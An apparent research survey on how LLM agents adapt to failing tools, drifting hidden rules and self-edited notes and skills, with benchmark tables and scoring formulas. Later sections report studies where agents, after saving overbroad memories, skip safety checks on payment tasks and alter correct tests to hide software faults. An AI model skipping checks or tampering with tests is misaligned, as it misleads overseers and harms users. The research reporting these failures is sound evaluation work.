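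*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion. The study compared five models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 120 people on a reworded version of the card test, and most of the models did better.

Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies differed in whether models could reason before answering. De Langis and colleagues did not allow this, because the human tests they were copying leave little time for conscious thought. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested the same three models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many series of ten correct answers each model completed, on average, within 64 cards. Thirty people averaged 4.7.

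| Format | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, direct answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text, direct answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Images, with reasoning | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Text, with reasoning | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Reasoning took the models from near-total failure to roughly human performance on text. Memorisation of a famous test is unlikely to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers replaced the cards with imaginary planets that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The age and size of the models may still explain part of the conflict, since de Langis and colleagues tested generally weaker models.

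Newer models still do worse with images than with text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and required only five correct answers in a row. The best models matched people on text. When weaker models sorted images, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out. Automatic notes that restated the situation each turn seemed to help on the harder image test, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance.

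Some perseverative errors are unavoidable, so a high count doesn't by itself show rigidity. A player can't know that the rule has changed until the old rule produces a wrong answer, and that answer counts as perseverative. In the study by Hao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors and 2.0 other errors per test when it reasoned about text. The rule changed about five times in each test, so even a perfect player would have made about five perseverative errors.

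The card test also gives perfectly reliable feedback. Once a player knows the current rule, a single "wrong" proves that the rule has changed. A high score therefore shows that a model can drop a rule that has been disproved, but not that it can judge whether a tool has changed when that tool sometimes fails anyway.

### Tools that stop working without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card test to agents with tools. The agent handles a series of requests to schedule meetings and has three groups of tools for looking up free times, but only one group works at a time. The tools' names and descriptions don't indicate which group is working, and a failed call returns a bare failure message.

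Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways: A starts working again, a third group, C, works for the first time, or B keeps working. The last is a no-change control with the same history as the other two. Each branch later splits again in the same way, for a total of 90 turns.

Ye measures the share of requests the agent completes, and also how well it concentrates its calls on the working group. If $s_k$ is the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group after the $k$th change, then

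$$\text{set-shifting accuracy} = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K$$

An agent that sends 50% of its calls to the right group after one change and 30% after the next scores 0.15. The table compares the control with the switch to C over 16 runs for each model.

| Model | Requests completed, no change | Requests completed, switch to C | Calls to the working group, no change | Calls to the working group, switch to C |
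|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 86% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 70% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 adapted best when measured by completed requests, but it sent a smaller share of its calls to the working group than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. It usually found group C but kept calling the other groups too, using all three in about half of its turns. The change doesn't fully explain this, because barely half of its calls went to the working group even in the control, where B kept working.

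An agent that searches three fare websites every time will find the flight even if two of them are down, without having to work out which. Whether this counts as adapting depends on the expense and effects of the calls. Searching all three is sensible if searches are free and failures are common. It would be wasteful if each search cost money, and harmful if the tools made bookings instead of searching.

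DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to commit to one group. In 12 of its 16 runs it had settled on B before C took over, and whenever it then failed to use C, it went back to B. This is classic perseveration. In another run it settled on A at the start and kept calling it through both changes. After C took over, it wrote "All failed" and drafted the email anyway, using times from a different tool. MiMo-V2.5, by contrast, rarely settled on any group, so it had no established choice to persist with.

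Ye reran one schedule for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with a clearer error message, which said the tool was temporarily unavailable. The models' set-shifting accuracy barely changed, though these were only a few runs.

The tool descriptions mattered more. In two other sets of tasks, Ye described the tool groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service that each returned different information. Agents used fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs when the groups were described as rivals. On cloud-storage tasks, GPT-5.5 used all five groups when they were described as parts of one service, but only about one when they were described as rivals. Some of the apparent hedging may therefore come from a reasonable reading of what the tools are for.

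Ye also added a short instruction telling agents to reuse the tool that last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it fails, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn.

| Model | Set-shifting accuracy without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 could evidently follow the working group but didn't do so by default. Part of its improvement was almost guaranteed, however, because the instruction forbids mixing groups, which had lowered its score. The two weaker models hardly benefited, so a deployer can't assume that adding a line to the prompt will fix the problem.

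The instruction also suits this test better than it would suit most real tools. Each group in the test either always works or always fails, so one failure is enough to show that a group doesn't work. The fare tool fails 10% of the time even when it is working, so the same instruction would make an agent leave it about once every ten calls. Ye suggests testing random failures next.

### Hidden rules that drift

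In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues study changes that an agent can discover only by comparing results. In one task, the agent manages a factory's production schedule. For each order, it sees eight measurements, such as the labour hours remaining, and picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. A hidden rule based on three of the measurements determines the best action.

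Each task has 96 cases in 12 batches. Before each batch, the agent may test up to 16 made-up cases, called probes, and see how good each action would be. Around the middle of the task, the rule changes without notice. One of the three measurements stops mattering and another replaces it, while one of the remaining two starts to have the opposite effect.

The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions nearly as good as the best. Random choices score 0% on average and perfect choices score 100%. The table shows this score, the average number of different probes, and change recognition. Change recognition measures how well the agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change match what really changed. The last two columns show how many points the main score rose or fell in two easier versions of the test. The researchers didn't run these versions for Gemini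 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Probes | Change recognition | Rule never changes | Past cases stay visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% | +0.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% | +14.7 | +17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% | +12.8 | −3.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% | +6.0 | +16.4 |
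| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% | +2.2 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% | +0.1 | +15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% | +0.6 | +5.7 |

Keeping the rule fixed raised scores by 5.3 points on average across seven models. The weakest models gained almost nothing, because they had hardly learned the first rule and so a change could barely lower their scores. GPT-6 Sol also gained little, but it ran far fewer probes when the rule stayed the same (57, compared with 99 when it changed), which may have offset some of the benefit.

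The standard test deletes completed cases from the agent's context, so the agent has to rely on its probes and past scores. Leaving the cases visible raised scores by 10.3 points on average, which suggests that models learn more from evidence they are given than from evidence they have to look for. The standard test is therefore harder than many real deployments, where an agent can usually see its earlier actions. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the cases visible, perhaps because it ran less than half as many probes and trusted cases that no longer applied.

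More exploration didn't reliably help. When the researchers required a minimum number of probes before every batch, the average number of probes across the seven models rose from 43 to 63, but the average score fell by 1.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 7.9 points. The choice of probes may matter more than the number, though the researchers didn't measure probe quality directly.

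The four most accurate models rank in the same order for change recognition as for accuracy, but not for the number of probes, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most and came third in accuracy. Across all eight models, though, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with change recognition and 0.92 with the number of probes. That difference is too small to mean much with so few models, so the experiment with compulsory probes is better evidence that running more probes isn't enough.

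The six models that had learned something before the change scored an average of 26.9 points lower in the next batch, and none fully recovered by the end. In 36% of all runs, agents gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change.

An agent can check for such a change by repeating an old probe. The results contain no random noise, so a different answer proves that the rule has changed. A given model tended to recognise more of the change in runs where it repeated more probes, but most models rarely repeated any. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per task on average. With a noisy tool, an agent would have to repeat the same check several times before a different answer was good evidence of a change.

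Agents also noticed more often when a new measurement began to matter (33.5% of replacements) than when a familiar one began to have the opposite effect (10.8% of reversals). In the factory task, a rising output rate at first favoured leaving the schedule alone and later favoured stronger action. After the change, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in output rate, and the results showed its new effect. For an order on a line whose output was falling steeply, the model still chose the strongest action when a mild one was best. At the end of the task, it described the output rate as having its old effect.

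## When an agent's standing instructions should be rewritten

An agent that misjudges a hidden rule does badly for the rest of the task, and if it saves the mistake in its notes, later tasks suffer too. The agent can judge a new plan against the task in front of it, but a lasting edit has to work on tasks it hasn't seen. A rough formula for the value of such an edit is

$$\text{value of edit} = N(ag - bh)$$

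where $N$ is the number of later tasks in which the agent reads the instruction. The edit helps in a share $a$ of them, with an average gain of $g$, and does harm in a share $b$, with an average loss of $h$. For a change of plan, $N$ is 1. For a lasting edit it may be thousands, and the agent has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from a few cases.

Software already makes many of these edits. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) studied skills, which are folders of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to need them. Over a third of the saved revisions to these skills carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot.

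### How revision methods decide

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that wrote itself advice after a failure. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it did this after a single failed attempt. The agent ended an attempt if it had taken more than 30 actions, or if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response. It then wrote down what had gone wrong and started the same task again with that advice in its context. It kept at most three pieces of advice, and nobody checked them. Over 12 rounds it completed 130 of 134 tasks, and its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that started again without advice.

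Because the agent retried the same tasks, this result doesn't show that its advice would help with other tasks. But bad advice could only harm later attempts at the same task, so it was reasonable for the agent to write advice after one failure.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, revise prompts that will apply to new tasks, so their method requires more evidence:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
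2. A language model reads the runs, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
3. The new prompt joins the pool only if it scores higher on the same batch.
4. The method also scores it on a separate validation set, and finally returns the prompt with the highest average there.

A batch of scores triggers the rewriting, which continues until the budget runs out, whether or not anything has gone wrong. With rewritten instructions, Qwen3 8B's average score across six sets of test tasks rose from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 and used far more runs.

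*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) updates an agent's notes after every task, whether or not the agent succeeded. A model draws lessons from the run and writes them as short bullet points, which ordinary software merges into the existing list. The method doesn't use a held-out test to decide which bullets to keep. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when the method could see correct answers during training, and to 57.2% when it could see only the results of running the agent's code. On a financial labelling task, updating the notes along the way raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the method could see correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when there was no reliable feedback.

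*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) limits how many edits are made to a skill file at once and keeps the new file only if it scores strictly higher on held-out tasks. A separate model reviews a batch of successes and failures, then proposes additions, deletions and replacements. The method records rejected edits so that the model can avoid proposing them again. On separate test tasks from six benchmarks, the resulting skills raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy by 23.5 points. On spreadsheet tasks, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 80.7%, compared with 72.9% for a skill written by people.

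A rule that accepts a new skill only if it scores strictly higher than the old one can still reward luck. Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of solving each of 30 held-out tasks. If an evaluator tests the same skill twice, the second score will be strictly higher about 45% of the time. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) found evidence of this problem when it ran SkillOpt and GEPA on the benchmark τ³-bench, starting from a three-word skill. On the tasks used for selection, SkillOpt appeared to gain 10.0 points and GEPA 6.7. Replaying their acceptance rules with unchanged skills produced the same gains with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.74, respectively.

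On test tasks, the three-word skill scored 65.3% and 68.0% in two runs, and the revised skills scored 60.0% and 68.0%. Learned skills did help on another benchmark, AutoBench, adding 18 to 19 points. Most of that gain came from tasks the agent could sometimes solve without them.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao et al., 2026) also tests whether a lesson is too broad. After an episode, the agent writes a lesson as a hypothesis with a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. The method temporarily applies the lesson to tasks it should help with, similar-looking tasks where it could do harm, and tasks the agent already solves. It then saves the lesson, rejects it, or narrows the precondition and tries once more.

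In one run, the method saved 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 because they did too much harm on other tasks, even though they had helped enough on their target tasks. When the researchers removed the tests for overbroad lessons, the share of saved lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. The success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%, so that score alone would have revealed little of the damage. These comparisons are more informative than the paper's ranking against other methods, which mixes results from different underlying models.

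Some methods have a model read the edit instead of testing it. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a reviewing model scores how well a revised skill preserves the old rules and how general it is, and both scores must exceed 0.5. Reading the edit may not be enough, as Tang and colleagues' agent did worse when a model's judgement replaced their executable tests. Agrawal and colleagues searched for a harmful prompt and found one that only added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, yet cut GPT-5 Mini's success on a set of maths problems from 76% to 10%.

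A deployer can also wait to revise an agent's prompt until tests show a systematic decline in performance. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends running these tests on a schedule and revising the prompt offline. The deployer then checks the new prompt against benchmarks and releases it gradually. The guidance warns against automatic changes during operation because one bad update can affect every agent in use. It reports no measured gains, but the approach suits system prompts, which an agent isn't allowed to rewrite on its own authority.

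### How one outage becomes a permanent rule

Suppose the agent is about to book the 10:40 flight at €240 when the airline's website goes down. Two hours later the site is still down, and the 13:15, which another airline sells for €270, is filling up. The agent sensibly books the 13:15, then saves the note, "This airline's website doesn't work. Always book with another airline."

Over the next year the agent makes 100 bookings, and the first airline has the best flight for 40 of them, by an average of €30. Its website is down 1% of the time, and finding this out costs the agent €1 in wasted effort. The note saves that euro in 0.4 bookings on average, and loses €30 in the other 39.6:

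$$100 \times (0.004 \times €1 - 0.396 \times €30) \approx -€1{,}188$$

If the website had closed for good, the note would instead have saved €40 by preventing 40 failed attempts. The agent would therefore have to be about 97% sure the closure was permanent before writing the note. The same failure can justify a change of plan without justifying a lasting edit. To book the 13:15, the agent only had to believe that the website might stay down until the seats were gone.

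A single failure also reveals little about where a lesson applies. The outage might be a reason to avoid this airline, any airline's website, or just this website on that afternoon. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that single runs often produce "anecdotal fixes", whereas batches reveal recurring errors. An editing prompt in *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) likewise includes the instruction that failures alone "do not justify an edit".

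An agent that follows the note also can't learn that the airline's website is working again, because it never visits the site. A better note would include the date of the outage and an instruction to try the website first, then look elsewhere if it fails.

### When one failure is enough

Some single failures justify a lasting edit. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that renames an input and changes the unit for amounts. If a payment fails and the provider's documentation confirms the change, the agent has no reason to wait for a second failure, since every later payment that uses the old unit could be for the wrong amount. The edit should cover the payment call, the conversion of amounts and any examples that use the old unit, but not unrelated rules about refunds.

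The decision to rewrite standing instructions should therefore depend on whether the evidence identifies a lasting cause and the tasks it affects, not on the number of failures alone. A notice of a permanent change can provide both pieces of information, which an outage page lacks.

A severe failure can also justify changing the instructions before anyone knows the cause. If an agent deletes a customer database, the deployer should immediately require approval for further deletions. The deployer can replace that rule with a narrower one after investigating.

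Waiting for more evidence has risks too, because it may slow an agent's revision of outdated rules. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated trading tasks to compare an agent that saved rules from single episodes with one that used a rule only after several episodes had supported it. Relative to an agent that saved nothing, the single-episode agent scored 0.46 points lower on new tasks similar to those it had learned from, while the cautious agent scored only 0.04 lower. But when the market changed so that an old rule no longer held, the single-episode agent improved by 0.72 points after two updates, while the cautious one got worse by 0.18. The improvements after the change were not statistically significant once corrected for multiple comparisons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

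### How saved instructions go wrong

Repeated rewriting can destroy useful detail. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that had 66.7% accuracy when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next update, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes. Their own method therefore adds and edits separate bullets instead of rewriting all the notes at once.

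Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether the rewriting or the underlying experience makes memories faulty. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes and gave it the correct solutions to turn into general lessons. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but its accuracy fell to just over half within ten rounds when it rewrote them after each puzzle. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

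They also let coding agents manage their own notes over 400 steps of similar puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Without notes | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it did without notes. Agents that kept records of individual puzzles often did at least as well as those that had to summarise them. But *Hippo* (2026) found the same rise and fall when an agent kept adding lessons without merging or removing any, so simply adding lessons is not a solution either. An agent could keep the original records as evidence and revise its general lessons only occasionally.

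Lessons can also fail to transfer. In Lin and colleagues' trading tasks, SkillOpt raised scores by 0.76 points on new tasks similar to the training ones, but lowered them by 0.27 on tasks that presented information differently or had different opponents. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points, but only where the unseen tasks still produced the kind of failure the lessons addressed.

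Lessons transfer poorly partly because they lose the conditions under which they apply. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives an example in which the sensible advice "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". An agent that followed the new version could never open a result.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how dangerous this can be. In its experiments, agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to keep asking, and the agent then saved a note about the session. A judging model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended it with "Just proceed."

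The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, where a check would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check less than 1% of the time without notes, but in 66% to 81% of runs with them, depending on the set of tasks. Giving the models a full transcript of the original session instead of a note usually did less harm, but was still worse than giving them no memory, so the models also overgeneralized from accurate records. Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the rates don't estimate how often agents skip such checks in ordinary use.

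A correct lesson can cause harm in the same way. In another experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests. They later worked on faulty software whose tests were correct, where they should have reported the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 instead altered the test to hide the fault in 3% of runs without notes, 54% with notes from one earlier repair session and 82% with notes from ten.

Errors in an agent's instructions can also spread to the backup copies. Yuan, Jia and colleagues ran four sequences of 16 updates, in which a model rewrote the complete set of instructions at each update. The instructions were correct after 56 of the 64 updates. All eight failures came from one mistake, which persisted through later rewrites and got into a saved version meant for recovery. A system that edited only the relevant parts was correct after all 64 updates, but it also had an automatic repair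 step and restored old versions directly, so the smaller edits may not explain all of its advantage.

### Testing whether an edit was warranted

An edit should help with the tasks that prompted it without damaging anything else. Yuan, Jia and colleagues express this as a product:

$$J = R \times K \times B \times X$$

Each factor is 1 or 0. $R$ is 1 if the agent can now do the tasks that the change had disrupted, $K$ is 1 if it can still do the tasks that should be unaffected, $B$ is 1 if it follows all the rules that apply, and $X$ is 1 if it delivers the required outputs. One failure makes the score zero, so a large gain on the disrupted tasks can't compensate for breaking something else.

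The table applies this kind of test to two notes about the airline. The "ban" is an instruction never to book with the airline, and the "fallback" is an instruction to try the airline's website first and look elsewhere if that fails.

| Test | Situation | Ban | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out task | The website is down during a new booking | Pass | Pass, after one wasted attempt |
| Similar-looking case | The website is slow but works | Fail | Pass |
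| Retention | The website works and has the best flight, as it did before the outage | Fail | Pass |
| Reversal | The website recovers after a month's closure | Fail | Pass |

An evaluator who used only the first test would slightly prefer the ban, because it saves an attempt. The held-out bookings must also be new. If the evaluator uses them to choose between several notes, the final comparison needs another set, because the winning note may have scored best by chance. Lin and colleagues also run the agent with its saved notes switched off. If it does equally well without them, the notes didn't cause the improvement.

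Small tests can miss rare harms. If a lesson causes no failures in 16 similar-looking cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for a note about seat preferences but not for one about payments.

Stricter tests also reject good edits. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, requiring an edit to improve performance without harming earlier skills cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%. But the stricter rule rejected a beneficial edit in 16.5% of decisions, while the looser rule rejected none. The stricter rule was no better at predicting which edits would help on new tasks, so most of the added safety came from accepting fewer edits.

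In the reversal test, Lin and colleagues gave agents three episodes with one trading rule, then two with a changed rule. None of the nine methods they tested reliably revised the old rule. A deployer can reduce this risk by giving each saved rule an expiry date or a condition for rechecking it. Tang and colleagues' method keeps monitoring lessons after saving them, and stops retrieving any that cause too many failures. This would catch a note that leads to failed bookings, but not the ban on the airline, because bookings with other airlines would still succeed. To catch the ban, the agent would occasionally have to check the banned airline's website and compare its fares.

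## How to score adaptability and compare agents across tasks

Scores for changes of plan and goal depend on the choice of test cases, just as scores for saved notes do. Most benchmarks consist mainly of cases where the agent should change course, so an agent that always changes course could do well on them.

### What existing measures count

The table shows which of the four outcomes (warranted change, missed change, needless change and rightly holding course) each kind of measure can detect.

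| Measure | What it counts | Example | Outcomes it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | Runs that end with the task done | AGIBenchmark, by Zhu and colleagues | Warranted and missed changes, mixed with unrelated errors |
| Loss after a change | Success without the change minus success with it | AGNI, in *When Successful Strategies Fail* | Warranted and missed changes, with some allowance for ordinary ability |
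| Recovery given exposure | Right responses among runs that met the fault | ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues | Warranted and missed changes |
| Speed of recovery | Turns until the agent takes up a new goal | AgentChangeBench, by Rana and colleagues | How late a warranted change came |
| Wasted effort | Repeated or surplus tool calls | AgentChangeBench | Some missed and some needless changes, without separating them |
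| Immediate response | Whether the next few actions fit the new request | DynaRev, by Zhang and colleagues | Warranted and missed changes |
| Recognition | Whether the agent correctly describes what changed | AdaExploreBench, by Wang and colleagues | None directly |
| Errors after learning a rule | Wrong answers while a rule that the agent has learned still holds | Card sorting, by Haznitrama and colleagues | Needless changes |

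Only the card-sorting measure isolates needless changes. Haznitrama and colleagues treat a rule as learned after three correct answers in a row, then count the model's errors until the rule changes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* similarly separates "set-loss errors", in which a player abandons a category that was just correct, from perseveration. These measures rely on clear feedback after every answer, which agents that use tools rarely get.

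Measuring only final success can miss a needless change of plan. Suppose the 10:40 flight is still on sale at €240, but the agent drops it and books the 13:15 at €270. The booking meets every constraint, so the agent gets full credit, although the traveller pays €30 more for nothing. The loss after a change compares two success rates, so it can miss this too. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original solution fails on it, so none of its changed tasks tests whether an agent can ignore a harmless change.

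Measures of wasted effort don't distinguish failing to change a plan from changing it unnecessarily. An agent that resubmits a sold-out booking ten times makes unnecessary calls, and so does one that searches five other websites for a seat it never lost. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) proposes a narrower measure, "plan churn", for agents that plan a path. An agent is churning if, within a short period, it replans often and rewrites much of the start of its path but hardly reduces the path's cost. In a simplified simulation, *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* found that making agents wait longer before replanning reduced churn, but waiting too long lowered task success.

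A test can detect both kinds of error if the same signal calls for different responses in different runs. In part of AGIBenchmark, the agent's first attempt at an operation, such as a booking, returned an ambiguous status. The operation had taken effect in half of these runs, and the agent should have repeated it only in the other half. The agent could tell which case it was in by checking the state of the system.

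In runs designed to give an ambiguous reply, the fifteen models completed 67 of 180 when the operation had taken effect but only 14 of 180 when it had not, compared with 70 of 180 matching runs with a normal reply. Ambiguous replies would therefore have seemed almost harmless in a test where the operation always took effect. Zhu and colleagues decided to split the results by whether the operation had taken effect only after collecting them, but the difference is large. In 235 of the 310 runs where an agent received the ambiguous reply, it did not successfully check the result or repeat the operation.

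### Separating sensitivity from readiness to change

An agent may miss a change because it can't recognise a trigger or because it is reluctant to act on one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate these causes with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. For changes of course, the hit rate $H$ is how often the agent changes when it should, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often it changes when it shouldn't. Then

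$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero if the agent changes course equally often in both kinds of run. The criterion $c$ is negative for an agent that tends to change course and positive for one that tends not to.

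The figures in this example are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes course when it should | 90% | 70% |
| Changes course when it shouldn't | 60% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.03 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.77 | 0.38 |

On a test where every run calls for a change, A scores 90% and B scores 70%. But B is much better at distinguishing runs that call for a change from runs that don't. If B changed more readily at the same sensitivity, it could also reach a 90% hit rate, with a false-alarm rate of 30%, half of A's.

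Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast in When2Call, a benchmark that tests models' decisions about whether to call a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't). Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

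In the FLIPACT test, a model answers paired questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and whether to use one in a dangerously wet room. Both questions require the same knowledge, so the correct answer depends only on the state of the room. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. Size did not determine the criterion, and two releases of the same-sized Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral.

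The researchers could also change the criterion separately. They shifted a model's internal activations so that it acted more readily, then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. This made four models readier to act without significantly changing their sensitivity. Their accuracy on held-out questions rose by one to five points, because all four had started out too reluctant to act. Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity, at least on questions of the same kind. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of training an agent needs. But FLIPACT's short questions don't involve abandoning a plan already under way, so its findings apply to replanning only by analogy.

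The formula for $d'$ gives an infinite value if an agent never makes one of the two errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people recognised AI teammates, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, a perfect agent scores about 3.96 on a test with 20 runs of each kind and 4.67 on one with 50. Near-perfect scores from tests of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

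The formula also scores every change the same way. If the 10:40 sells out and the agent books an overnight flight, the change still counts as a hit, so the evaluator has to record the unauthorised change of goal as a separate error.

### How often agents should change, and what mistakes cost

The choice between A and B also depends on how often circumstances call for a change. If they do so in a share $p$ of runs, the expected loss per run is

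$$L = p\,(1-H)\,C_{\text{missed}} + (1-p)\,F\,C_{\text{needless}}$$

where $C_{\text{missed}}$ and $C_{\text{needless}}$ are the costs of the two errors. The table sets both costs to 1 and adds two fixed rules for comparison.

| Share of runs that call for change | Agent A | Agent B | Always change | Never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
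| 10% | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A does better than B only when more than about 71% of runs call for a change. When nearly all or nearly none of the runs do, a fixed rule beats both agents. An evaluator should therefore report how well "always change" and "never change" would have done, since a low loss may only mean that the right answer was nearly always the same.

The choice between A and B can reverse when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. When 10% of runs call for a change, A is better than B only if a missed change does more than 22.5 times as much harm as a needless one. That could be true of an agent that pays invoices, where missing a fraudulent change of bank details costs thousands of euros and an unnecessary check takes a few minutes. It is unlikely for an agent that chooses between similar flights. The harm from a needless change also has to include the burden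 on other people, which Tewari represents with the stability price.

The hit and false-alarm rates can help predict performance in a new setting only if the agent behaves the same way there. Telling an agent how common something is can change its behaviour. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether an AI had written a text. When the prompt raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text at either share. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, compared with 1.19 for the criterion. An agent told that its tools often fail may similarly become more likely to abandon them, so an evaluator who gives this warning should also give it in runs where every tool works.

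### Comparing results across tasks

Even a clearly defined loss can favour different agents depending on how the evaluator expresses it. On AGNI's version of Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 28.0% to 13.3%, and Kimi-2.6's fell from 73.8% to 61.4%.

| Comparison | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in success rate | 14.7 points | 12.4 points |
| Share of successes lost | 53% | 17% |
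| Increase in number of failures | 20% | 47% |

GPT-OSS-120B lost a much larger share of its successes, but Kimi-2.6 had the larger increase in failures. The share of successes lost is the most relevant figure for adaptability, because it measures how much of its original performance an agent lost after the change. A deployer who has to repair every failure may care more about the number of failures, and should also look at the original success rates.

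Ratios become unreliable when their denominators are small. An agent that solves 4 of 100 original tasks and 2 of 100 changed ones has lost half of its successes, but one more success on the changed tasks would reduce the loss to a quarter. The same problem affects measurements of how much of the adaptation gap a note about the change recovers. If the gap is 2 points and the note raises success by 3, the recovery is 150%.

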